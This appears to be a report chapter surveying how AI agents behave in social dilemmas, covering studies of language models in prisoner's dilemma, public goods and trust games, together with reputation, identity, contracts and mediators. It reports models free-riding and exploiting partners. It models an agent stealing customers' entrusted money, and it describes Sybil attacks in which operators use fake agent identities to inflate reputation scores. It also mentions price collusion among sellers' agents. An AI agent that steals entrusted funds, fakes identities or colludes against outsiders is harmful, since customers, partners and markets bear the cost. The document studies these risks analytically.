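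Some of this generosity came from confusion. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating and did so fully after round 50. When Fontana and colleagues showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, so the long prompt had evidently made it lose track of what the opponent was doing.

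Models that reason before answering often behave quite differently. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas with each of eight models or settings and counted how often each cooperated:

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
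| **DeepSeek** | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | The same model with extended thinking: 96 |

They also tested GPT-4o in a public goods game. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once and in 33% when it first went through fifteen reasoning steps. GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and one of its lists ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", so some of the drop may come from a goal that the steps introduced rather than from thinking longer.

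Reasoning shows a model that defecting gives it a higher payoff. A model that cooperated only because it hadn't noticed this will stop, but an agent with a concern weight above the threshold can make the same calculation and still cooperate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour fits the second case, although a trained rule in favour of cooperating would look the same. Models can also defect without reasoning, as DeepSeek-V3 does. The newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round dilemmas defected with or without it.

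*Corrupted by Reasoning* found a similar divide in a longer game. Seven agents each received 20 tokens in each of fifteen rounds, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 before the group shared them. In each round, agents could choose a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment, and o1-mini contributed 5.4. But not every reasoning model was a free-rider. At its medium setting, o3-mini contributed 11.1 and never gave 5 tokens or fewer.

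A GPT-4o classifier found cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often in the explanations of agents whose cooperation grew than in those of agents whose cooperation collapsed. Yet in one sample, Llama gave a selfish reason for contributing everything, saying it would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each token returns only 0.23 to the player who contributes it, so the claim is false unless other members reward the contribution. The free-riding o1-mini had done its arithmetic correctly.

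### Concern, habit and obedience

A cooperative move could come from concern for others, from a habit copied from training text, or from an attempt to do what the prompt's author seems to want. Researchers can separate these causes by varying how much the move helps others. An agent that gives weight to others' outcomes should stop giving when its gifts help nobody, while an agent following a habit may keep giving.

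The exact size of a gift can help show why an agent gives. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. Each point given away lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 1, so an agent that puts a fixed weight w on the other player's payoff should keep everything if w is below 1 and give everything if w is above 1. GPT-4o divided the money equally in 99% of Li and Shirado's trials. A fixed weight alone could not produce that result, but a strong enough guilt term or a habit of splitting things in half could.

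Presenting a game as a story with a moral element raises cooperation, though by very different amounts across models. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, introduced MoralSim, which retells the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as stories about honouring a contract, protecting users' privacy or making a cleaning product safely. They tested nine models against partners that always cooperated or always defected, and gave the models no explicit goal. GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20% in the neutral version to 68% in the moral stories. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate in the moral stories, at 76%, while Qwen-3-235B rose only from 0% to 8%.

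These scores do not measure concern for the partner. In the privacy story, two companies split the market equally if both respect privacy, but a company that alone violates it takes 75%. The violator gains what its rival loses, so concern for the rival would prevent the violation only if the model gave the rival's outcome more weight than its own (w above 1). A model that respects privacy here is more plausibly protecting the users, who are not players, or following a rule against misusing data. Either may be desirable, but neither implies that the model would make sacrifices for another agent.

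Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, came closest to a direct test. Their game has six players, who start with 40 units each, and lasts ten rounds. Every round, a player gives nothing, two units or four units to a common pool. Unless the pool reaches a target of 120 by the end, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a probability set by the experimenters. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. When the probability is below one half, the group does better on average by contributing nothing.

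At zero risk, the catastrophe cannot happen, so a contribution costs the giver and helps nobody. No concern weight, however large, can justify it. Four of the five models contributed anyway in groups made up of their own copies:

| Units contributed at zero risk | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Own payoff stated as the only goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
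| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording made little difference to the results, although the original prompt had called the pool a climate account and said that the group "must" reach the target, which could have led the models to simply obey. Stating the goal changed the results much more, so Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite had apparently treated meeting the target as their task until the prompt gave them another. Both models correctly answered separate questions about which strategy paid more at different levels of risk, but they did not act on this knowledge in the game.

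Even with the selfish goal, these two models contributed about 20 units whether the risk was 10% or 90%. Strong risk aversion could explain that. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Grok's contributions barely changed under any condition. When its partners filled the pool without its help, it still gave an average of 16 units after the pool had reached the target. The prompt did not show a running total, so some of this may be due to arithmetic errors.

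Only the Gemini Flash-Lite and Grok groups reached the target every time. Gemini Flash-Lite gave 2 units in nearly every round at every level of risk, and Grok wasted most of its endowment. The study is a strong reason not to treat cooperation as evidence of concern when nobody has varied the benefit. However, the five models are mostly inexpensive ones and played only one game, so larger models may adapt better.

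### Cooperating with a copy

An agent may also have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself, even if it has no concern for the copy's outcome. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument about people in the 1980s and called it superrationality. If two players are equally rational and face the same problem, they will reach the same answer, so the only possible results are mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each. A player who understands this should cooperate, even with w = 0.

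Cooperating can be the better choice even if the partner is an imperfect copy. If the partner makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating earns 2q on average and defecting earns 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 3/4.

The standard objection is that a player's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Whatever the copy does, defecting earns 1 more, as it would against a stranger. Defenders reply that exact copies cannot choose differently, so it makes no sense to count on outcomes in which they do. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should consider what its choice reveals about its partner or only what the choice causes.

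Copies of an agent will make the same choice because they are alike, but that choice can still be a bad one. Huynh and colleagues' Qwen3-235B agents contributed 2 units round after round, but almost all gave nothing in the last round, so their groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Piche and colleagues' agents learned to be greedy while playing against themselves. Those agents were not told that they were alike, but telling them would not guarantee a good choice, because two copies can also be alike in expecting defection.

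In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players write strategies in plain language and a language model interprets them. One strategy is to treat others as they would treat it. When it meets another conditional cooperator, each side's move depends on the other's, so the strategies are consistent with either both players sharing or both taking. The language model chose sharing, which the paper describes as "not forced by logic alone". The result rests on the assumption that whoever wrote such a strategy wanted it to cooperate.

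*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested how models played games after receiving a graded score of their similarity to their partners. Some modern models responded consistently across different games, payoffs and wordings, while others behaved very differently. In the paper's model of how the LLMs reason, a high enough score can make cooperation an equilibrium.

Two further results cast doubt on whether the models were tracking real similarity. The kind of data behind the similarity score had little or no effect on cooperation, even though similarity on one kind of question may be weak evidence of similarity in a dilemma. Models also tended to rate themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning. An agent that takes every partner for a copy of itself would cooperate even with partners that don't intend to cooperate.

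Developers could train the superrational habit directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices of *homo moralis*, an idealised person from economics who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a person cooperates once that weight passes 1/2, the same threshold as for concern for the other player. The superrational habit and concern would lead to different behaviour in the dictator game, or in any other setting where one agent can help another that cannot do the same.

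### Whether competition removes concern

A concerned agent earns less than a selfish one when the two meet. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents it played with, and GPT-4o's cooperation declined over the ten rounds. If owners replace agents that earn little with agents that earn more, concern should gradually disappear, even if no owner wants that. Training each agent on its own reward removes concern faster.

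However, selfish groups do badly. All-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. Whether concern for others survives therefore depends on which agents meet. Suppose agents meet their own type with probability r and otherwise meet a random member of the population. In a prisoner's dilemma where a cooperator gives up 1 point to give its partner 2, cooperators earn more than defectors if r is above 1/2, because the benefit then goes to other cooperators often enough to make up for the loss. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule.

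Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that tend to copy whichever model earns more, and found that population size can matter too. With six agents, enough for one game, the process favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave the least. At a 90% risk, these groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. With thirty agents mixing freely, the process favoured Gemini Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because groups with many Qwen agents kept failing. This is encouraging for cooperation but is little evidence of concern, because Gemini's equal shares were a fixed habit.

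Developers also do not have to select models by how much they earn. They can test each release for concern and discard models that lack it, much as breeders keep a trait that would disappear in the wild. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a cooperation rate of 96% with extended thinking, which suggests that a developer can add reasoning without losing cooperation. A developer whose agents often deal with one another also has a commercial reason to preserve cooperation, since it sells to both sides and its customers gain when their agents cooperate.

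This reply is weak because the people who use a model can also change how it behaves. A bakery owner judges an ordering agent by that bakery's results, and can retrain an open model on them or add a sentence to its prompt. In Huynh and colleagues' study, one such sentence ended most of the giving at zero risk, although that giving was pure waste. Selection by developers is thus most likely to preserve concern where the developer controls the model and sees how whole groups perform, as when one company runs all the agents. In an open market, unconditional concern is hard to sustain because every greedy newcomer profits from it. Concern is easier to sustain among agents that withhold help from those who exploit them, but these agents need to know how their partners behaved before.

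## Repeated dealing and reputation

An agent that places no value on its partner's outcome may still cooperate if it would lose more later by defecting than it would gain now. The two bakeries' agents order from the same mill every week, so if one pads its order this week, the other can pad its own orders from then on.

### The chance of meeting again

Suppose two selfish players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability d that they will play another. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting in every later round. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 in the current round, a gain of 1. In each later round, that player gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. Defecting therefore does not pay if the players can expect at least one more round on average. The expected number of further rounds is

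d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d)

which is at least 1 when d is at least 1/2. If d is 0.9, the players expect nine more rounds, so a defector gains 1 and loses 9.

In general, d must be at least the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner, and the concern weight w must exceed that ratio.

Reaching this threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium at any d, because a player who cooperates with a constant defector only lowers their own payoff. The threat of punishment also depends on each player seeing what the other did and recognising the other player when they next meet.

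### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The winner was tit-for-tat, a very short program by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again. It can never outscore its partner in a single match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won on total points because it cooperated steadily with many other programs, while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores.

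Tit-for-tat punishes a single defection for only one round. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 3 and then 0, instead of 2 in each round. It gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if there is one, so d must again be at least 1/2 to deter the defection.

Mistakes are a serious problem for both strategies. Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Under tit-for-tat, it echoes back and forth:

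| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Second player** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

Each player now alternates between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5 instead of 2, until another mistake breaks the pattern. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes forgiving a defection. If it forgives with probability g, a defector gains 1 and expects to lose 2 × d × (1 − g) in the next round. With d at 0.9, the strategy can forgive up to 44% of defections before players benefit from defecting.

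Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or 1. After a mistake, two such players both defect once and then both return to cooperating. But the strategy cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects.

### A known last round

Two selfish players who know that round ten is the last will both defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It requires each player to expect the other to follow the whole chain of reasoning, except in the last round, where defecting is the better choice whatever the other player is thinking.

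In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play one another. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier. The other four cooperated in every round, so they did not take even the simplest step of the backward-induction argument, which is to defect in the last round.

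Newer models also differ. In 20-round games that de Melo and colleagues ran against a generous scripted partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. Someone who knows which model runs a supplier's agent could therefore predict how the agent will treat the final order of a contract. Leaving the end date open is an easy precaution, and it was enough to keep GPT-5 cooperating.

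### How language models answer a defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models of its time in ten-round games. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got nothing. After one scripted partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the partner cooperated in the other nine rounds.

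This looks like a grudge, but it also earned GPT-4 more points. Because the script never retaliated, GPT-4 earned 90 points, whereas forgiving the partner would have earned 72. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, which meant the defection might have been an accident.

Pal and colleagues examined forgiveness more systematically. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round, in a game that paid 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to its victim. All five models always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation, but they differed after one player had exploited the other:

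| | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after exploiting its partner | Closest textbook strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Forgiver |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| **GPT-4o** | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Grim trigger |
| **GPT-5** | 0 of 50 | 27 of 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Generous tit-for-tat |

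Forgiver defects once after a partner exploits it, then offers to cooperate again. A constant defector that meets it gets payoffs of 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as it would get from steady cooperation. If the game might end at any time, the defector does better than it would by cooperating, because the 5 comes first. Claude's strategy still won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, presumably because none of the other four was designed to exploit it.

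The models responded differently to changes in incentives. Pal and colleagues varied the chance that the game would end after each round from 1% to 50%. GPT-5 and Gemini became less cooperative as the expected game got shorter, while Claude and Llama did not change. Llama did not need to change, because it was playing grim trigger, which can sustain cooperation in this game as long as d is at least 1/2. Claude's failure to adjust was a mistake, since Forgiver becomes easier to exploit as the game gets shorter. When the researchers raised the cost of cooperating, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to almost constant defection, as a selfish player would, but Claude kept the same strategy until the cost equalled the benefit.

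Some models defect because they analyse a long game as if it had one round. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found this in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, one of five small open models they put through a set of tests called *SODE*. The model assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but in a repeated game p depends on the model's own behaviour.

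In 30-round games, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous scripted partners than with extortionate ones, which cooperate just enough to keep the other player cooperating. The gap rose to 80 points when Jung and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not earn the highest total. Two models without reasoning training cooperated at nearly the same rate with both kinds of partner. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, cooperated 28 points more often after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

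Larger models seem to reciprocate without the reminder. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and in 18% with extortionate ones.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found much weaker reciprocity when copies of a model played each other. The game had ten announced rounds and counted penalties, which the players had to keep low. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. That leaves the ratio of cost to benefit unchanged, so it should not matter to a player who cares only about the penalties. Yet cooperation varied across the scales for every model:

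| | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

In all five models, each move depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's, which is closer to habit than to tit-for-tat. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also cooperated more at every scale when prompted to be selfish than when prompted to be cooperative. Han and colleagues could not explain this and did not check whether the models had understood the penalties.

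Akata's, Han's and some of Pal's games all had ten announced rounds, yet cooperation ranged from almost none to almost total, so a known last round cannot explain the difference. The partners and prompts varied more. De Melo and colleagues' scripted partners were plainly generous or plainly extortionate, so a model could easily tell which kind it faced. Han's models played against equally erratic copies of themselves, in a game with penalties, odd numbers and assigned personalities. Strong models can evidently reciprocate when the partner's conduct is clear, but a confusing prompt can override that ability, at least in the cheaper models Han and colleagues used.

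### When longer memory reduces cooperation

Tit-for-tat requires remembering only one move. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing models more of the past often reduced cooperation. Copies of seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The models saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or higher in the other 10.

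The prisoner's dilemma was the game least affected by the number of past rounds models could see. Five of the seven models cooperated almost constantly if they could see at least one past round, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. In the public goods game, the rate for the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 4%, while Llama 3.3 70B's stayed near 100%.

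The most likely cause is that old defections remained in the prompt and kept provoking new ones. Liu and colleagues tested this with a game in which players trust a partner with money. They kept the two most recent rounds and replaced the other 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models, which rules out the length of the prompt as the main cause. But a partner that has cooperated for 78 rounds deserves more trust, so the result does not prove that the models are too sensitive to the past.

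Written reasoning often made the decline steeper because the models used it to list past offences. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it answered immediately. Training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning raised its cooperation in the public goods game with eighty visible rounds from 50% to almost 100%. However, 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate, and it is unclear whether it would still punish a defector.

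A long record can also distort behaviour towards cooperation. In Fontana and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating with a constant defector when given the full history. A short, accurate summary of the partner's conduct may work better than a complete transcript for both problems.

### Reputation and the problem of punishment

Many agents will deal with a given partner only once, but cheating can still hurt them if the next partner hears about it. Suppose everyone meets a new partner in each round and cooperates unless they know that the partner is a defector. Let q be the probability that a new partner knows an agent's record. A cooperator gets 2 per round. A defector gets 3 from partners who do not know its record and 1 from those who do, for an average of 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better if q is above 1/2, which is again the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit.

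This calculation assumes that nobody blames a player for defecting against a defector. But if the record shows only moves, an agent that refuses to help a defector looks like a defector itself. To protect its own record, the agent may then help the defector, who goes unpunished.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a rule that solves this problem. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they defect against anyone who broke it. Cooperating with a rule-breaker also breaks the rule, so the next partner defects against a player who does so. A rule-breaker gains 1 now but, if it stays for the next round, gets 0 in that round instead of 2. The rule therefore works when players have at least an even chance of staying for another round.

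Reputation requires a lot of information, because players have to know what their partner did, to whom, and whether that player deserved it. Friedman and Resnick assumed a complete public history. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes earlier research in which leading reputation rules became unstable once observers had seen different things. It also cites evidence that gossip can sustain cooperation among language-model agents if they read one another's messages before acting.

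Reputation also depends on someone reporting bad behaviour. Friedman and Resnick recount that eBay users hesitated to leave negative comments because they feared getting one in return, and the site's founder had to urge them to do it. After a mishap, one seller sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. Reporting is itself a public goods game, because an honest report helps every future customer but may harm the person who writes it.

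Language models take reputation into account. Jung and colleagues gave their small models a score for each new partner in one-round games. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. Telling the reasoning models that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by only 12 points. They responded far more to their partner's reputation than to their own, even though only its own reputation gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues, who compared several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, likewise found that repeated play worked less well when partners changed from round to round.

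### Agents that can be copied, reset or renamed

A bad record does not deter players who can change names for free. They can cheat, return as newcomers and receive cooperation again, so Friedman and Resnick's rule fails. Full cooperation is still possible in theory if everyone responds to any defection by defecting against everyone forever, but a single malicious player or mistake would then end cooperation for the whole population.

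A sturdier solution is for established players to defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. In the standard game, a player that cheats and then changes its name gains 1 from cheating but gets 0 instead of 2 as a newcomer. Cheating is therefore no more attractive than it would be with fixed names. But honest newcomers are treated the same way, and each of these meetings produces 3 points in total instead of 4. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large population where players can rename themselves and sometimes make mistakes. The loss could be considerable among AI agents, because an operator can start a new agent for every task, and most of the population might then be newcomers.

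An operator can also run many copies under different names and have them praise one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Public registries that store feedback about AI agents have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. According to *AgentValve* (2026), manipulating the scores is very cheap, with a median fee of about five cents per record. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that no current standard guarantees that two agents are really distinct.

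Better formulas can only partly protect reputation scores from fake identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that no symmetric reputation score, meaning one that treats all raters alike, can withstand them. Some scores that start from raters the user already trusts can withstand them, but these scores are of little help to an agent that knows nobody.

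An agent whose memory is reset forgets who cheated it. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, all seven models cooperated less than 15% of the time when they saw no history. An agent can also keep its name while its behaviour changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swapping an agent's underlying model as a threat to agent identity. If a model upgrade made a bakery's ordering agent less cooperative, the agent would still have its good record from before the upgrade.

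### Persistent identity as a remedy

A record attaches most naturally to the principal, who still exists after an agent is gone and who loses business when the record is bad. All of a principal's copies would then share a single reputation. A supplier that meets a different copy each week would in effect be dealing with the same partner, which raises both d and q. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified principal, so that others can disregard many endorsements that all come from one owner.

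Limiting each person to one identity need not expose anyone's real name. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an authority give each person one permanent pseudonym for each setting, such as an auction site or a group of support forums, and use encryption to keep the pseudonym separate from the person's identity. AI agents would need one pseudonym per principal, because if each agent had its own, a principal could get more pseudonyms by creating more agents. Someone would still have to check that each principal is real and registers only once. Principals could get around that check by registering shell companies, which may be almost as easy to discard as agents.

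Even a permanent record may not keep an agent honest, because a good reputation also gives it more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either earn fees on the money customers entrust to it or take part of that money and start again. Suppose an agent handles $10,000 a month, earns a 2% fee and could steal half the money. Stealing brings in $5,000 instead of $200. If the business has a 90% chance of continuing each month, an agent that steals gives up an average of nine more months of fees, or $1,800, so stealing is more profitable. A better reputation that doubled the monthly volume would not make the agent more honest, because it would double both the fees and the possible theft. A fixed charge for registering a new name would matter less as the volume grew.

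A deposit that grows with volume can change this result. If the agent forfeits a $4,000 deposit when it steals, theft nets $1,000, only $800 more than the monthly fee, so honesty pays better. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also tie up money, making honest work less profitable. An owner with little capital might be unable to enter the market, an objection Friedman and Resnick also raised to entry fees.

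Persistent identity also strengthens cooperation that outsiders would rather prevent, since sellers who recognise one another can punish whoever cuts prices.

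## Contracts, mediators and markets

Repeated dealing and reputation deter an agent from defecting because it would lose something later, while a contract makes it lose something immediately. In game theory, a contract is a set of payments between the players that depend on what each of them does. The payments move points from one player to another without changing the total.

### How a contract changes the game

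Suppose two players in the standard prisoner's dilemma agree that a player who defects while the other cooperates will pay the other p. The payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | p, 3 − p |
| **Player defects** | 3 − p, p | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperating partner if 2 is more than 3 − p, and against a defecting partner if p is more than 1. Both conditions hold when p is above 1, so a payment of, say, 1.5 makes cooperation the dominant action for a player with no concern for its partner. Neither player owes anything when both cooperate.

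The same idea works in the three-player public goods game, where contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 before any payments. If each contributor can collect a payment from each of the other two players, any payment above 0.25 is enough to make contributing the better choice. Payments between contributors cancel out.

Rosenschein and Genesereth's arbiter had to compel both agents to make the agreed moves. Here, an authority only has to compel the payment, and the players can still defect if they are willing to pay.

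The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. A player gains by accepting if the other accepts too, because each then gets 2 instead of 1. But if one refuses, the other gains nothing by accepting, so it is still an equilibrium for both to refuse and defect. One-sided promises don't solve this problem, since Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that such promises cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

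### How a mediator works

A mediator is a third party that makes the move for any player who delegates to it. It announces its plan in advance. In the simplest useful plan, it cooperates for everyone if all the players delegate, and otherwise defects for those who did. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates alone | Partner defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
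| **Player cooperates alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Player defects alone** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both players delegate, each gets 2. A player who withdraws gets 1 or 0 instead, so delegating is an equilibrium. It is also safe, since no other choice does better, whatever the other player does. The mediator's plan resembles grim trigger, but the retaliation comes in the same round, so it works even if the players never meet again.

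A mediator can help where payments are impossible or pointless, for instance when an heirloom worth little to anyone else is at stake. However, the players must trust the mediator to follow its plan, and it must actually control their moves. Navigation apps are a familiar approximation because they can coordinate the routes of drivers who follow them.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

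Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation, using the same models for each. They tested the models in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and two other games.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Two sellers at $5 earn $5 each, but either could earn $6 by dropping to $4. The same reasoning leads both down to $2.

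In the trust game, an investor who has already given a partner $1 decides whether to add another $4. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If the investor adds the money and the partner shares, each gets $10. But the partner would get $20 by keeping everything, so a wary investor keeps the $4, and each ends up with $4.

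The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was told to maximise its own points. In repeated play, the same players had an 80% chance of playing another round together after each round, and they saw the three most recent rounds. In the reputation tests, partners changed every round. A player saw either its partner's recent record or a longer one that also covered what the partner's earlier partners had done. For contracts and mediators, each model drafted a proposal and the players voted on which to use.

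A theorem in the same paper applies to any game with an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. It shows that contracts and mediators can, in principle, support the preferred outcome in equilibrium, as can repetition and the longer reputation record if another round is likely enough. The proof uses versions of grim trigger in which players punish by returning to the original equilibrium. These threats are credible because each player does best by returning to it when the others do. The shorter reputation record supports the preferred outcome only under a weaker standard, which lets players threaten punishments they would not want to carry out. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

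In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| | Average with all six models mixed equally | Average after selection by payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, longer record** | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Reputation, shorter record** | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
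| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the only one that often cooperated without a mechanism. It did so about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

Reputation did poorly partly because the models misused it. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. The longer record contains enough information to tell a justified defection from an exploitative one, but it did no better than the shorter record and perhaps worse.

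Contracts beat mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The models were fairly good at drafting contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of their proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the partner did, and in the public goods game 94% did. A group needs only one good draft if its members recognise it. Drafting was harder in the trust game, where every model except Claude succeeded with only 50% to 67% of its drafts.

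The last column of the table comes from a simulation by Tewolde and colleagues in which models that earned more gradually displaced those that earned less. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models disappeared and payoffs fell even further. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that failed to cooperate earned less and lost ground, and 90% to 100% of outcomes became cooperative.

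The contract's lead over repetition also depends on the experimenter's software having made every payment automatically and for free. Repetition needs no authority, and after selection it did almost as well as the contract.

### A market inside one system

Markets extend exchange from a single agreement to a whole population. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to build a system similar to Miller and Drexler's agoric systems.

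Each agent has a bid, a balance of money and two prompts for the same underlying model. One prompt describes the conditions under which the agent should act, and the other describes what it should do. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder wins the right to act and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the system, and the last one receives the reward for the finished task.

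Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 7 on a problem with a reward of 10:

| | Pays | Receives for a correct answer | Profit if correct | Profit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | 2 | 5 from the executor | 3 | 3 |
| **Executor** | 5 | 7 from the verifier | 2 | 2 |
| **Verifier** | 7 | 10 as the reward | 3 | −7 |

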